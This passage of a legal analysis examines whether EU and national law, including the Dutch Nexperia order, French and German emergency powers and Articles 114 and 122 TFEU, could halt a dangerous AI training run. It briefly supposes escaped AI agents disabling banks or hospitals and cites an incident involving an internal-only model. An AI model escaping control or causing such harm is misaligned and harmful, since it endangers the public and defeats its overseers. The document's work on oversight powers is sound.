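B could invoke these cases if it had a parent company in another member state or rented its cluster from a company there. A may not be able to invoke them. If A is a Finnish company training on a Finnish cluster for its own use, the situation has no cross-border element, and free movement law normally does not apply. A would then have to rely on the Finnish constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, which also protects property.

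### Whether the AI Act stops states from acting

A developer could also argue that the AI Act prevents national governments from restricting training. Recital 1, as reproduced on the EU AI Act website, states that the Act ensures free movement and so prevents national governments from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI systems unless the Act explicitly permits it. Training is part of development, and the Act does not authorise any state to halt it.

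Serious scholarship supports this argument. Member states share the power to regulate the internal market with the Union, and may use it only where the Union has not. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the Act occupies the field for all AI systems, including the many on which it imposes no duties. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* (2026), an article in the Common Market Law Review, even suggests that the Act's main effect is probably to displace national rules. On this view, the Act's silence about an activity can mean that the legislators wanted it to be free of regulation. The research exclusion fits that reading well, since the legislators wanted to leave developers free to innovate.

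The argument for the opposite answer starts with Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply" to development before release. A law that does not apply to an activity can hardly stop member states from regulating it. A protocol to the treaties supports this, since it provides that when the Union acts in an area of shared competence, it takes over only the elements that its act governs. Article 1 of the Act lists harmonised rules for supplying and using AI systems and for placing general-purpose models on the market, but none for development. Only the recital mentions development, and a recital cannot create a prohibition. The recital also refers only to systems, not models, so a literal reading that leaves C's model outside the military exclusion also leaves B's model outside the ban on national restrictions.

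The second answer is better for training, because Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius discussed marketing and use. They were also writing about the 2021 draft, which had neither a research exclusion nor rules on general-purpose models. The case for the second answer is even clearer for a genuine national security measure, since Article 2(3) preserves the member states' competences "in any event".

A police order against one dangerous run, under a law that applies to every kind of danger, would be hard to challenge on the basis of recital 1. A national statute that banned all training above 10^26 FLOP would be easier to challenge, especially if its stated purpose was to make AI products safer. The government would be wise to notify the draft statute to the Commission under the directive on technical regulations and wait three months, unless it could show urgency, because national courts must refuse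 to apply technical rules that a state should have notified and did not.

### The Dutch order against Nexperia

In September 2025 a Dutch minister intervened in the chip company Nexperia under a law that no minister had used in 73 years. The minister acted within a day of deciding to intervene. Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech, and makes chips for cars and consumer electronics.

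According to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025), the Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets ministers issue binding orders in extraordinary circumstances to keep essential goods available, if the economics minister consents. The orders can restrict the use or transfer of goods.

The economics minister, Vincent Karremans, signed the order on 30 September. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) refers to "recent and acute signals" of serious governance failures that threatened technological knowledge in Europe. Karremans believed that production capacity, money and intellectual property were going to a foreign entity linked to the chief executive, and according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, he considered this a threat to national economic security.

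According to Taylor Wessing (2025), Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for up to a year. Normal production could continue, but the minister could block or reverse company decisions. Anyone affected could go to court.

A separate court case moved just as fast. On 1 October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, found "well founded reasons to doubt" how Nexperia was being run, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The public learned of the minister's order only on 12 October.

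By then China had restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and European carmakers were soon short of chips. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order, which had been in force for 50 days. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension "a constructive step" and welcomed China's measures to restore supplies as a show of goodwill.

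The court's measures against Zhang stayed in place, and the litigation grew:

- In September 2026 Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and others in China for carrying out the Dutch measures, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026), a state media report. A Chinese court froze stakes in five Nexperia subsidiaries worth about €274 million (Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026) has the details).
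- In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and others in the Netherlands for $2 billion. Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reports that it accuses them of building a competing supply chain in China. A Dutch court also granted an injunction to protect Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).
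- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, including a requirement to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech will appeal and says that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The order's speed is encouraging for an official who wants to stop a run, but the order froze the company's structure and let the factory keep operating. The same order addressed to B would prevent it from moving its chips abroad or dismissing its head of safety, but the training would still finish on day 90.

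The Dutch minister could instead try ordering the data centre's owner not to use the accelerators for B's run. Baker McKenzie's description of the Act suggests that orders may restrict use. But the Act is meant to keep goods available for an emergency, so the minister would have to claim that the state might need the chips, even though his aim is to stop anyone from using them.

The precedent also doesn't settle whether "economic security" is a good enough reason for such an order under EU law, and no EU court appears to have decided this. Car chips are easier to compare with the petrol in *Campus Oil* than with the gravel in *Xella*, but the answer is not obvious.

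### What other national laws offer

The table compares powers in France, Germany and Italy, with the general types of power that most member states have in some form.

| Power | Who signs | What the authority must show | Could it stop a run in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French requisition (Defence Code, Articles L2212-1 and L2212-2) | The Council of Ministers, or the prime minister in urgent defence cases | A present or foreseeable threat to the population, the territory, the institutions or essential activities | Yes, by taking over the cluster |
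| French prefect's powers (General Code of Local Authorities, Article L2215-1) | The prefect, who represents the state locally | An urgent threat to public safety that the prefect's ordinary means cannot handle | Yes |
| German economic emergency law (Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz) | The federal government | A state of tension or defence, or specific approval by the Bundestag | Only in a crisis close to war |
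| German police law (for example Section 11 of Hesse's Public Security and Order Act) | The police or a local safety authority | A concrete danger to public safety | Yes |
| Italian golden power (Decree-Law 21/2012) | The Council of Ministers | A threat of serious harm to essential security interests from a company decision or a takeover | No |
| Investment screening (for example Article L151-3 of France's Monetary and Financial Code) | Usually the economics minister | A foreign investment that endangers public order or security | No, unless earlier conditions allow it |
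| Grid emergency powers (for example Section 13 of Germany's Energy Industry Act) | The grid operator | A danger to the electricity system | Yes, but only to protect the grid |
| Planning law | Usually the local authority | A breach of land-use or building rules | Rarely |

**France.** The requisition power, which Parliament rewrote in 2023, covers any person, goods or services the state needs to counter a threat. Like the Dutch Act, it is a weak basis for stopping a training run, because the state does not need B's chips. A government could argue that it needs control of the cluster to secure it, and that it may then leave the machines idle. The state would have to compensate the owner.

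A simpler option in France is an order from a prefect, who in an urgent case may requisition goods and services and prescribe "any useful measure" until the threat has passed. Prefects used this power in 2022 to make staff at blocked fuel depots return to work. The order must give reasons. If it violates a fundamental freedom, a developer can ask an administrative judge to suspend it, and the judge must rule within 48 hours.

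French law may even allow a halt without a specific statute. In May 2024 the prime minister blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots. On 1 April 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that a prime minister may block an online service in exceptional circumstances, for as long as those circumstances require. It annulled this block, however, because it had no end date and the government had not tried milder measures first. By then the block had been over for ten months, and an urgent application against it had failed. A halt order with the same defects might also stop a training run before a court annulled it, though the state could then owe damages.

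**Germany.** The emergency law on the economy could hardly be used to stop a training run, because it requires a crisis close to war. The Energy Security Act of 1975 is easier to use, but it covers companies that run critical energy infrastructure, and a data centre is not energy infrastructure. The federal government used the Act in September 2022 to put the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, a Russian oil company, under a trustee, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the decision in March 2023. If the Act did cover an AI company, a trustee could tell the company's staff to stop training.

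Police law gives the authorities broader powers. Each German state has its own police law, and Hesse's matters most to data centres because of the large cluster around Frankfurt. The authorities may take any necessary measure against a concrete danger, meaning a sufficient probability that harm will occur in the foreseeable future. They may also seize objects, which could include servers, to avert a present danger. In an emergency they can address the order to someone who did not cause the danger, such as the data centre's owner, which the Commission has not found a way to do.

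Police in Frankfurt would have difficulty proving a concrete danger, because few officers could judge whether a checkpoint can help someone make a pathogen. They would need evidence from the intelligence services or the AI Office. Under German constitutional law, the legislature is also expected to write specific rules for recurring serious interferences with rights, so the police's general power may support one halt but not a policy of halting large runs.

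**Italy and investment screening.** Italy's "golden power" rules require companies to notify the government of certain decisions and takeovers in strategic sectors, including artificial intelligence. The government normally has 45 days to impose conditions or veto the move. In 2023 it used the power to limit the influence of the Chinese state company Sinochem over the tyre maker Pirelli. The rules don't cover a decision to continue a training run, but they may cover moving the company's technology abroad, so Italy could use the power to keep A's checkpoints in the country.

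Ordinary investment screening has the same limitation. Ministers review who buys a company, so they have no occasion to intervene if nobody is buying. But if a foreign group acquired B, the minister might approve the deal on condition that B give notice of any later large runs and suspend them on request. Breaking that condition would be unlawful whether or not the AI Act covered the run. The condition would need a real link to the security risk posed by the foreign owner.

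The example cluster probably needs about 28 megawatts of electricity, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of servers and cooling. A grid operator can physically cut that supply, and backup generators would keep the chips running only until the fuel ran out. But the operator may disconnect a customer only to protect the grid, and EU law requires it to treat customers without discrimination, so it would be misusing its authority if it disconnected B because of what B was computing.

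A member state can refuse a new grid connection or a building permit, but this works better before a data centre exists. The Netherlands restricts new data centres that cover more than ten hectares and need at least 70 megawatts, so this rule would not cover the example cluster. Once the owner has a valid permit, an authority can usually revoke it only for a breach or on narrow grounds with compensation, and few permits restrict what the computers calculate.

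### Which developer a state could stop

A state can most easily stop a training run that it commissioned. If C trains a model for the French defence ministry, the ministry can suspend or cancel the contract without using any emergency power, though it may have to pay. But the ministry wants the model, so the main checks on the run are the French parliament, auditors and courts.

C's position changes if the cluster is in another member state. If C trains a model in Frankfurt for the French ministry, the German authorities keep their police powers over the building, and Article 346 does not oblige Germany to host the work. In practice, the two governments would settle the matter between themselves.

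Suppose French intelligence learns on day 45 of B's run that one of B's employees is passing checkpoints to a terrorist group. The prefect signs a halt order on day 47, when the run is 52% complete. That is about a week sooner than the Commission could impose an interim measure, even on the most optimistic estimate. A judge could review the order by day 49. B would argue that dismissing the employee and changing the passwords is enough. The prefect could defend a halt of a week or two while investigators check who else had access, but probably not one for the rest of the run.

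A is in much the same position, because the prefect need not show that A is a provider, has customers or intends to sell. This is the main advantage of national law. If the danger is real, A's claim that the model is for internal research does not help it. If the only evidence is that the run is large, the order would probably fail against both companies.

If B is foreign-owned, the state may give way under political pressure. Suppose B belonged to a group based in a powerful country, and the state gave way after 50 days, as the Dutch government did. An order issued on day 40 would then delay the end of the run until day 140. B would have paid about €48 million for idle chips but would still have its model.

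### If the run moves to another member state

A national halt order has no legal force in other countries. Suppose everything B needs to resume training fits into 15 terabytes. At 10 gigabits per second, B could copy it to another country in less than three and a half hours. B would then have to find 20,000 available accelerators, which may take weeks, but after that it could continue training where it left off.

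The first state can make this harder by ordering B to seal the checkpoints and not to move them. Such an order interferes with free movement inside the Union. A 2018 regulation also forbids national rules that confine non-personal data to one country, unless public security justifies them and they are proportionate. The evidence that supported the halt should usually support this order too. The order must also cover backups, and it comes too late if B already stores copies abroad.

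The second state has no duty to recognise the order. Its own authorities would have to find a danger under their own law, and the evidence might be intelligence that the first state does not want to share. Some governments might prefer the investment to stopping the run. The export rules described above offer little help because they barely restrict transfers within the Union.

The first state could threaten B's sales on its territory instead. But if B serves customers over the internet from its new home, the E-Commerce Directive limits what other states can do. They may not restrict online services from another member state for reasons within the directive's scope, except on grounds such as public policy or public security, according to the provision an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in case C-188/24. A state relying on such an exception must normally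 ask the home state to act first and notify the Commission before stepping in. In an urgent case it can act at once, but it must then notify both as soon as possible and explain the urgency. The threat would not affect A, which has no customers. A government that plans a halt should therefore talk to the likely host countries before it serves the order, because the copying can begin as soon as the developer hears of it.

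## How the Union could create the missing power

A halt order that worked in all 27 member states would need a new Union law. The most realistic option is an amendment to the AI Act under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the internal market article. Judging by recent experience, that would take at least seven months. The Council could legislate within weeks under the treaty's emergency article, but the Court of Justice might well annul the measure.

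### What the internal market article allows

Article 114 lets Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws so that the internal market works better. When the Court annulled the tobacco advertising directive in 2000 (case C-376/98), it mainly objected that the ban was too broad. Newspapers cross borders, so different national rules on the advertisements in them can obstruct trade. But the ban also covered café ashtrays and cinema advertisements, which mostly stay in one place, so banning them did nothing for trade. A law under Article 114 must therefore remove real obstacles to trade, prevent likely future ones, or remove appreciable distortions of competition. The Court added that once a law meets these conditions, public health may be the decisive reason for its content. The same should be true of public safety.

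*Swedish Match* (C-210/03, 2004) shows that a market law can include a ban. The Union had prohibited the sale of snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, everywhere except Sweden. Some member states had already banned it and others might have chosen different rules, so the Court accepted a uniform prohibition. A Union ban on *selling* certain models would have a similar justification.

Stopping production goes a step further, but product law also allows this. Under the Union's medicines directive, a manufacturer needs a licence even for medicines made only for export, and the authority can suspend production. Article 114 can also support emergency orders. Since 2012 ESMA, the Union's financial markets authority, has had the power to restrict short selling, a bet on falling prices, when it threatens financial stability and national authorities have not dealt with the threat. ESMA must review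 each restriction at least every three months. The United Kingdom challenged this power and lost in 2014. Legislators could probably give the Commission a similar power over developer B, which trains in order to sell.

### A model that nobody sells

Developer A's lawyers would cite the tobacco advertising judgment. A model that never leaves the company crosses no border, and no member state appears to have a statute on training that could obstruct trade. They would argue that the legislators were using the market as a pretext to regulate a danger.

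Two existing laws weaken that argument. The firearms directive rests on Article 114 and restricts who may possess certain weapons, even if they never sell them. In 2019 the Court rejected the Czech Republic's challenge to the stricter 2017 version. The 2010 directive on animal experiments goes further and bars anyone from starting a project without an authority's approval, even in basic research with no product in view. The authority can later withdraw its approval. The legislators relied on Article 114 because differing national rules distort trade in products that companies develop through such experiments.

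Unlike firearms, A's weights are not traded goods. A drafter could avoid this problem by regulating the computing instead of the model. The example developer rents its 20,000 accelerators, which are traded goods, and renting them out is a service that companies offer across borders. A rule that data centres may not supply computing for a very large run without a safety check would apply to both A and B. The authority could also locate the data centres to which the rule is addressed.

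That version would probably survive a legal challenge, but the legislators would need evidence that national rules on large runs had begun to diverge or soon would. The Union's case would be stronger if one or two member states had already banned such runs.

### The special position of research

The Union and its member states share competence over research. In most shared areas, member states lose their power to legislate where the Union has acted. But under Article 4(3) TFEU, the Union's exercise of its research competence "shall not result in Member States being prevented from exercising theirs". The Union can run research programmes and attach conditions to its funding, but it cannot use this competence to take research policy away from the states.

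The Union could write a right to suspend large training runs into the terms on which it allocates its share of computing time on JUPITER, the supercomputer in Jülich that it co-funds through its EuroHPC programme. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than the example cluster, so such conditions would have some practical value. The right would not apply to A or B, which rent their chips privately.

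A law on another treaty basis can affect research despite Article 4(3), as the animal directive shows. The Court determines the legal basis from a law's aim and content, so the recitals and articles of a training law would both have to be about safety and the market. Letting national authorities sign the orders against universities and public laboratories would also help. Under the animal directive, national authorities decide on each project, and no EU institution can overrule a member state's choice of what to study.

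The closest existing text to a halt order is an environmental law, the 2009 directive on genetically modified micro-organisms, which lets an authority suspend or terminate laboratory work when new information changes the assessment of the risk. A drafter could copy the wording, although the directive's treaty basis, now Article 192 TFEU, suits the escape of microbes better than a leak of model weights.

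### Emergency measures without Parliament

Article 122 TFEU lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" in a spirit of solidarity, particularly when supplies run short. The Commission proposes the measures, and the Council decides on them without a vote in Parliament. The Council needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the Union's population.

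The Council adopted five such regulations during the 2022 energy crisis. The table also includes two later uses and shows how far the example run would have progressed if the Commission had made its proposal on day 10.

| Regulation | Proposed | Adopted | Days | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting gas demand | 20 July 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 16 | 29% |
| High energy prices | 14 September 2022 | 6 October 2022 | 22 | 36% |
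| Joint gas purchasing | 18 October 2022 | 19 December 2022 | 62 | 80% |
| Faster permits for renewables | 9 November 2022 | 22 December 2022 | 43 | 59% |
| Gas price cap | 22 November 2022 | 22 December 2022 | 30 | 44% |
| SAFE defence loans | 19 March 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 69 | 88% |
| Blocking Russian central bank assets | 3 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 9 | 21% |

Some of these laws restricted private business quite severely. The regulation on energy prices capped the revenue of many electricity producers, and the regulation on Russian assets forbids financial companies from returning them. A temporary regulation could similarly forbid all training runs above a certain size, and it would bind developers directly, without a separate order to each.

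The difficulty is the phrase "economic situation". If escaped agents had disabled banks or hospitals in several countries, the Council could plausibly describe a pause in large training runs as a response to economic disruption. A forecast that the next model will be dangerous is much less like the gas shortages of 2022. It is also hard to see how an order addressed to one company would be an act of solidarity between member states.

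The Court may soon say more about these limits. Parliament has asked it to annul SAFE, a programme of up to €150 billion in defence loans. Parliament argues in case C-560/25 that the regulation is really industrial policy and belonged under Article 173, and that the Council did not properly explain its choice of Article 122, according to the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025). Before the vote, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, warned of "undermining democratic legitimacy", according to the European Business Review.

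The Court does not appear to have ruled yet. Funding continues in the meantime because the action does not suspend the regulation, as Eunews noted. The European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE) through the reinforcement of European defence industry* reports that Parliament itself asked for the regulation's effects to continue for the time being. In late October 2026, Brussels approved a loan to Hungary that completed the first round (Euronews, *Brussels approves Hungary's €5.4bn defence loan*, 2026).

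A contribution to Verfassungsblog (2025) describes SAFE as part of a habit, formed during the pandemic and the energy crisis, of using emergency powers to bypass Parliament. Chieze, however, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, a paper for the military cooperation body Finabel (2026), lists urgency, exceptionality, temporariness and solidarity as the conditions for using Article 122 and expects the Court to uphold the regulation. A win for the Council would not settle whether Article 122 could be used to halt training runs, because SAFE offers loans to governments that want them. A halt order would restrict Charter rights, and the Court has been stricter about who may authorise such restrictions.

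### Trade, sanctions and the fallback clause

The other treaty articles could at best cover special cases.

Article 207, on trade policy, supports laws whose main purpose is to govern trade with non-EU countries. The Union could use it to require a licence for renting large clusters to foreign customers, which would close the cloud gap in the export rules. The article would not allow a ban on an EU company training for itself on EU machines. Parliament and the Council would adopt any such law under the ordinary legislative procedure.

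Article 215 is the basis for sanctions. The Council must first adopt a foreign policy decision, normally by unanimity, and then a regulation by qualified majority. The regulation could freeze the assets of a foreign developer that had attacked European networks, which would make it hard for that developer to pay for chips in Finland. But sanctions are a foreign policy tool, so they are poorly suited to stopping a domestic company's risky research project.

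Article 352 lets the Union act towards a treaty objective when no other article provides the power. A measure under Article 352 needs the European Parliament's consent and a unanimous vote in the Council, so a single government could block it. The German government may not vote for such a measure until its own parliament has passed a law allowing it to do so. The Court has held that Article 352 cannot extend the Union's powers beyond the general framework of the treaties.

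The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act contains no power to stop a dangerous activity. Its purpose is to keep goods, services and workers moving in a crisis. Since May 2026 the Council has been able to declare an internal market emergency, after which the Commission can ask companies for information and ask them to give priority to orders for essential goods. The Act also limits national restrictions, which could hinder a member state that tried to stop a dangerous activity itself.

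### Would a halt be proportionate?

Whatever the treaty basis, a court would test each order against the Charter. Article 13 protects scientific research, Article 16 the freedom to conduct a business and Article 17 property. The freedom to conduct a business is the easiest of the three to restrict, because the Court of Justice allows public authorities to intervene in it in many ways.

Suppose a new law lets the Commission suspend training. On day 40, evaluators find that B's checkpoint is much more helpful for making a pathogen than any model on sale. The Commission orders a 21-day pause and sealed storage of the checkpoints.

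Protecting life is plainly a legitimate aim. The Commission would also have to show that the danger is more than conjecture. In *Pfizer* (2002), which concerned a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, the EU's lower court held that an authority may act before science has fully established a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A test result on an actual checkpoint meets that standard, but the size of the run alone probably does not.

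The pause must also be capable of reducing the danger. B would point out that Grok-3 used far more compute, and argue that stopping B's run protects nobody if customers can already buy a stronger model. That argument is easy to answer here because the evaluators found an ability that models on sale lack. It could be decisive against an order based on general capability.

The next question is whether a milder measure would be enough. If B could remove the biology papers from its remaining data and lock down the checkpoint, the Commission would have to explain why those steps were insufficient. It might answer that nobody knows yet which data produced the ability and that finding out will take three weeks. That would be a good reason to stop the run for three weeks, but a weak reason to stop it for a year.

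The last step weighs the harm against the burden. A pause of 21 days costs B about €20 million in idle chips, nearly a quarter of the price of the run, but B keeps everything it has trained so far. A court would be unlikely to call that excessive compared with a credible risk of a pandemic. Deleting the weights would be harder to justify because Article 17 normally requires fair compensation when the state takes property. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), however, the Court accepted that authorities could have diseased farmed fish destroyed without paying the owners. The Commission would have to show that the weights posed a comparable danger and that sealed storage would not be enough.

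Freedom of science would matter more to A. A court would ask whether the order stops an experiment because of its danger or because of its subject. It would also look for an exception that lets safety researchers study the sealed checkpoint.

### Four ways to write the power

| Design | Legal basis and majority | Likely time to adoption | Best argument for | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
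| Narrow the research exclusion above a compute threshold | Article 114; Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | One to two years | It would cover models that never reach the market | Compute is a poor measure of danger |
| Add suspension of training to Article 93 | The same | Seven months to two years | It uses a procedure and an authority that already exist | Alone, it would not cover A |
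| Require a permit before large runs | The same | Two to three years | The authority decides before any weights exist | Developers could train elsewhere |
| Adopt a Council emergency regulation | Article 122; a qualified majority in the Council | Nine days to ten weeks | Speed | The legal basis may fail, and Parliament has no vote |

The estimates for the first three designs come from two precedents. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024 (European Parliamentary Research Service). The 2026 amendment took about seven months, up to the Council's final approval at the end of June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Although Parliament backed its version of the amendment by 569 votes to 45 (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*), talks with the Council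 collapsed once over machinery and medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*). A power to stop training would face more opposition than the amendment did.

To narrow the exclusion, the legislators would have to amend Article 2(8), which now excludes development until release. They would also have to add training to the Act's scope in Article 2(1), remove the matching exclusion from the definition of a general-purpose model, and count as a provider anyone who trains a model without selling it. If they left out any of these changes, A would have a defence.

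They would also have to choose a compute threshold. At the example's prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about €14 million, so a threshold at that level would cover many companies that are far from the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about €139 million and would leave out the example run. The best case for this design comes from the Hugging Face break-in, because a law that applied only from release would not have covered the model most involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, as Andrš quotes it, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

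**Amending Article 93** to add the words "suspend the training of the model" would end the argument about whether "mitigation measures" include a pause. The ordinary procedure would still be too slow for a 90-day run, so the legislators should also write interim measures into the Act, with a time limit and a prompt hearing, as they did for ESMA. They should add daily penalties and let the Commission address orders to the data centre's owner. These changes would work against B. Unless the legislators also changed the Act's scope, A would answer that it is not a provider.

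**A permit** would require the developer to show that the run is safe enough. If the authority has received no application for a large run, it can assume the run is illegal. But the authority would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, using the developer's plans and the behaviour of earlier models. A permit would also take time. The animal directive gives authorities 40 working days, or eight weeks. If B applied on day −30, when it settled its plan, it would get its answer around day 26. B would then pay about €25 million for idle chips, unless it had applied earlier or had a clause in its rental contract to cover the delay.

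The more serious objection is that a developer that can choose where to train could avoid the permit by training in Texas, since most AI computing is outside Europe. The legislators could require the same permit for selling the finished model in the Union, but this would bind B and not A.

**A Council regulation** is the only one of the four options that could be ready during an unforeseen training run. It suits a general pause after a disaster, when governments agree and companies may be stopping anyway. It would be a mistake as a routine tool, because the Court could annul it a year later and each new emergency would need a new vote.

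The most defensible package is an amended Article 93 with express interim powers, extended to unreleased models above a high compute threshold. It would let the Commission order a short pause on stated evidence, and leave the general permit for later if experience showed a need. Its weakness is that legislators would have to keep adjusting the threshold, as with any compute threshold, and they have not changed the present one since 2024.

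### Who has asked for a new power

No institution, government or trade association appears to have published a draft that would let a Union authority halt training. Debate in 2026 has mostly been about liability and enforcing the existing rules.

The Commission has no firm position. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, repeatedly said at the Dublin summit in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). President von der Leyen sounded more open in September, when she announced the talks with the laboratories about pacing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, called this backing for a slowdown, which overstates a plan to hold a meeting. Later that month the New York Times reported that she and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more, because of the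 cost if other countries did not follow (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

On 16 November, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group wrote that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that regulation should evolve with the technology (Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). They ask for stronger testing and safeguards where deployments are hard to reverse. Jahangir also reports that scientific advisers called for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use. A drafter could cite either to support narrowing the exclusion, but neither amounts to a request for a power to halt training.

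Members of Parliament such as Axel Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak see gaps in the law, but the remedy they discuss is making companies liable for harm, including harm during tests. The Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive and defended that decision in a debate on 22 October, where members disagreed about how far governments should regulate (Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Three weeks later Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

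Governments have also proposed international solutions. Uuk reports that 20 other countries signed an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board.

Civil society has asked for relatively little. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain demanded full use of the existing powers, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises as "from evaluations to market removal and fines". They also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their compute. Such checks matter for any later halt power, because an authority cannot enforce a compute threshold if it has to rely on the developer's own figure.

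Industry has had no draft to respond to, but it can be expected to oppose one. CCIA Europe opposed the Commission's interim measures even for models already on the market.

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and to review the whole Act by 2 August 2029. It must then propose amendments if they are necessary. The Commission can also propose them sooner, and Parliament can formally ask it to by a majority of all its members. If the Commission waited for the 2028 evaluation and the amendment then moved at this year's pace, a new power would exist in about March 2029.

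### What no Union law could take over

All four designs would have to respect Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. The Union can forbid a run because it endangers the public across the internal market, but it cannot decide what a member state's defence requires. Developer C would therefore stay outside a permit system as long as it trained solely for a ministry.

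The protection has limits. In 2021 the Court held that the Union's working time rules can apply to a soldier's ordinary guard duty but not to military operations. By the same logic, a general-purpose model does not become a matter of national security just because a ministry is one of its customers. If B signed a small defence contract on day 39 to escape a suspension on day 40, a court should treat the contract as a pretext.

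A pause would be harder to enforce if the host state's government objected. If the Commission ordered B to pause, the state could declare that its security depends on finishing the model. The Court could require the state to justify that claim, but the evidence might be secret and the judgment would come long after day 90. In the meantime, the Commission would depend on that state to switch off the machines.
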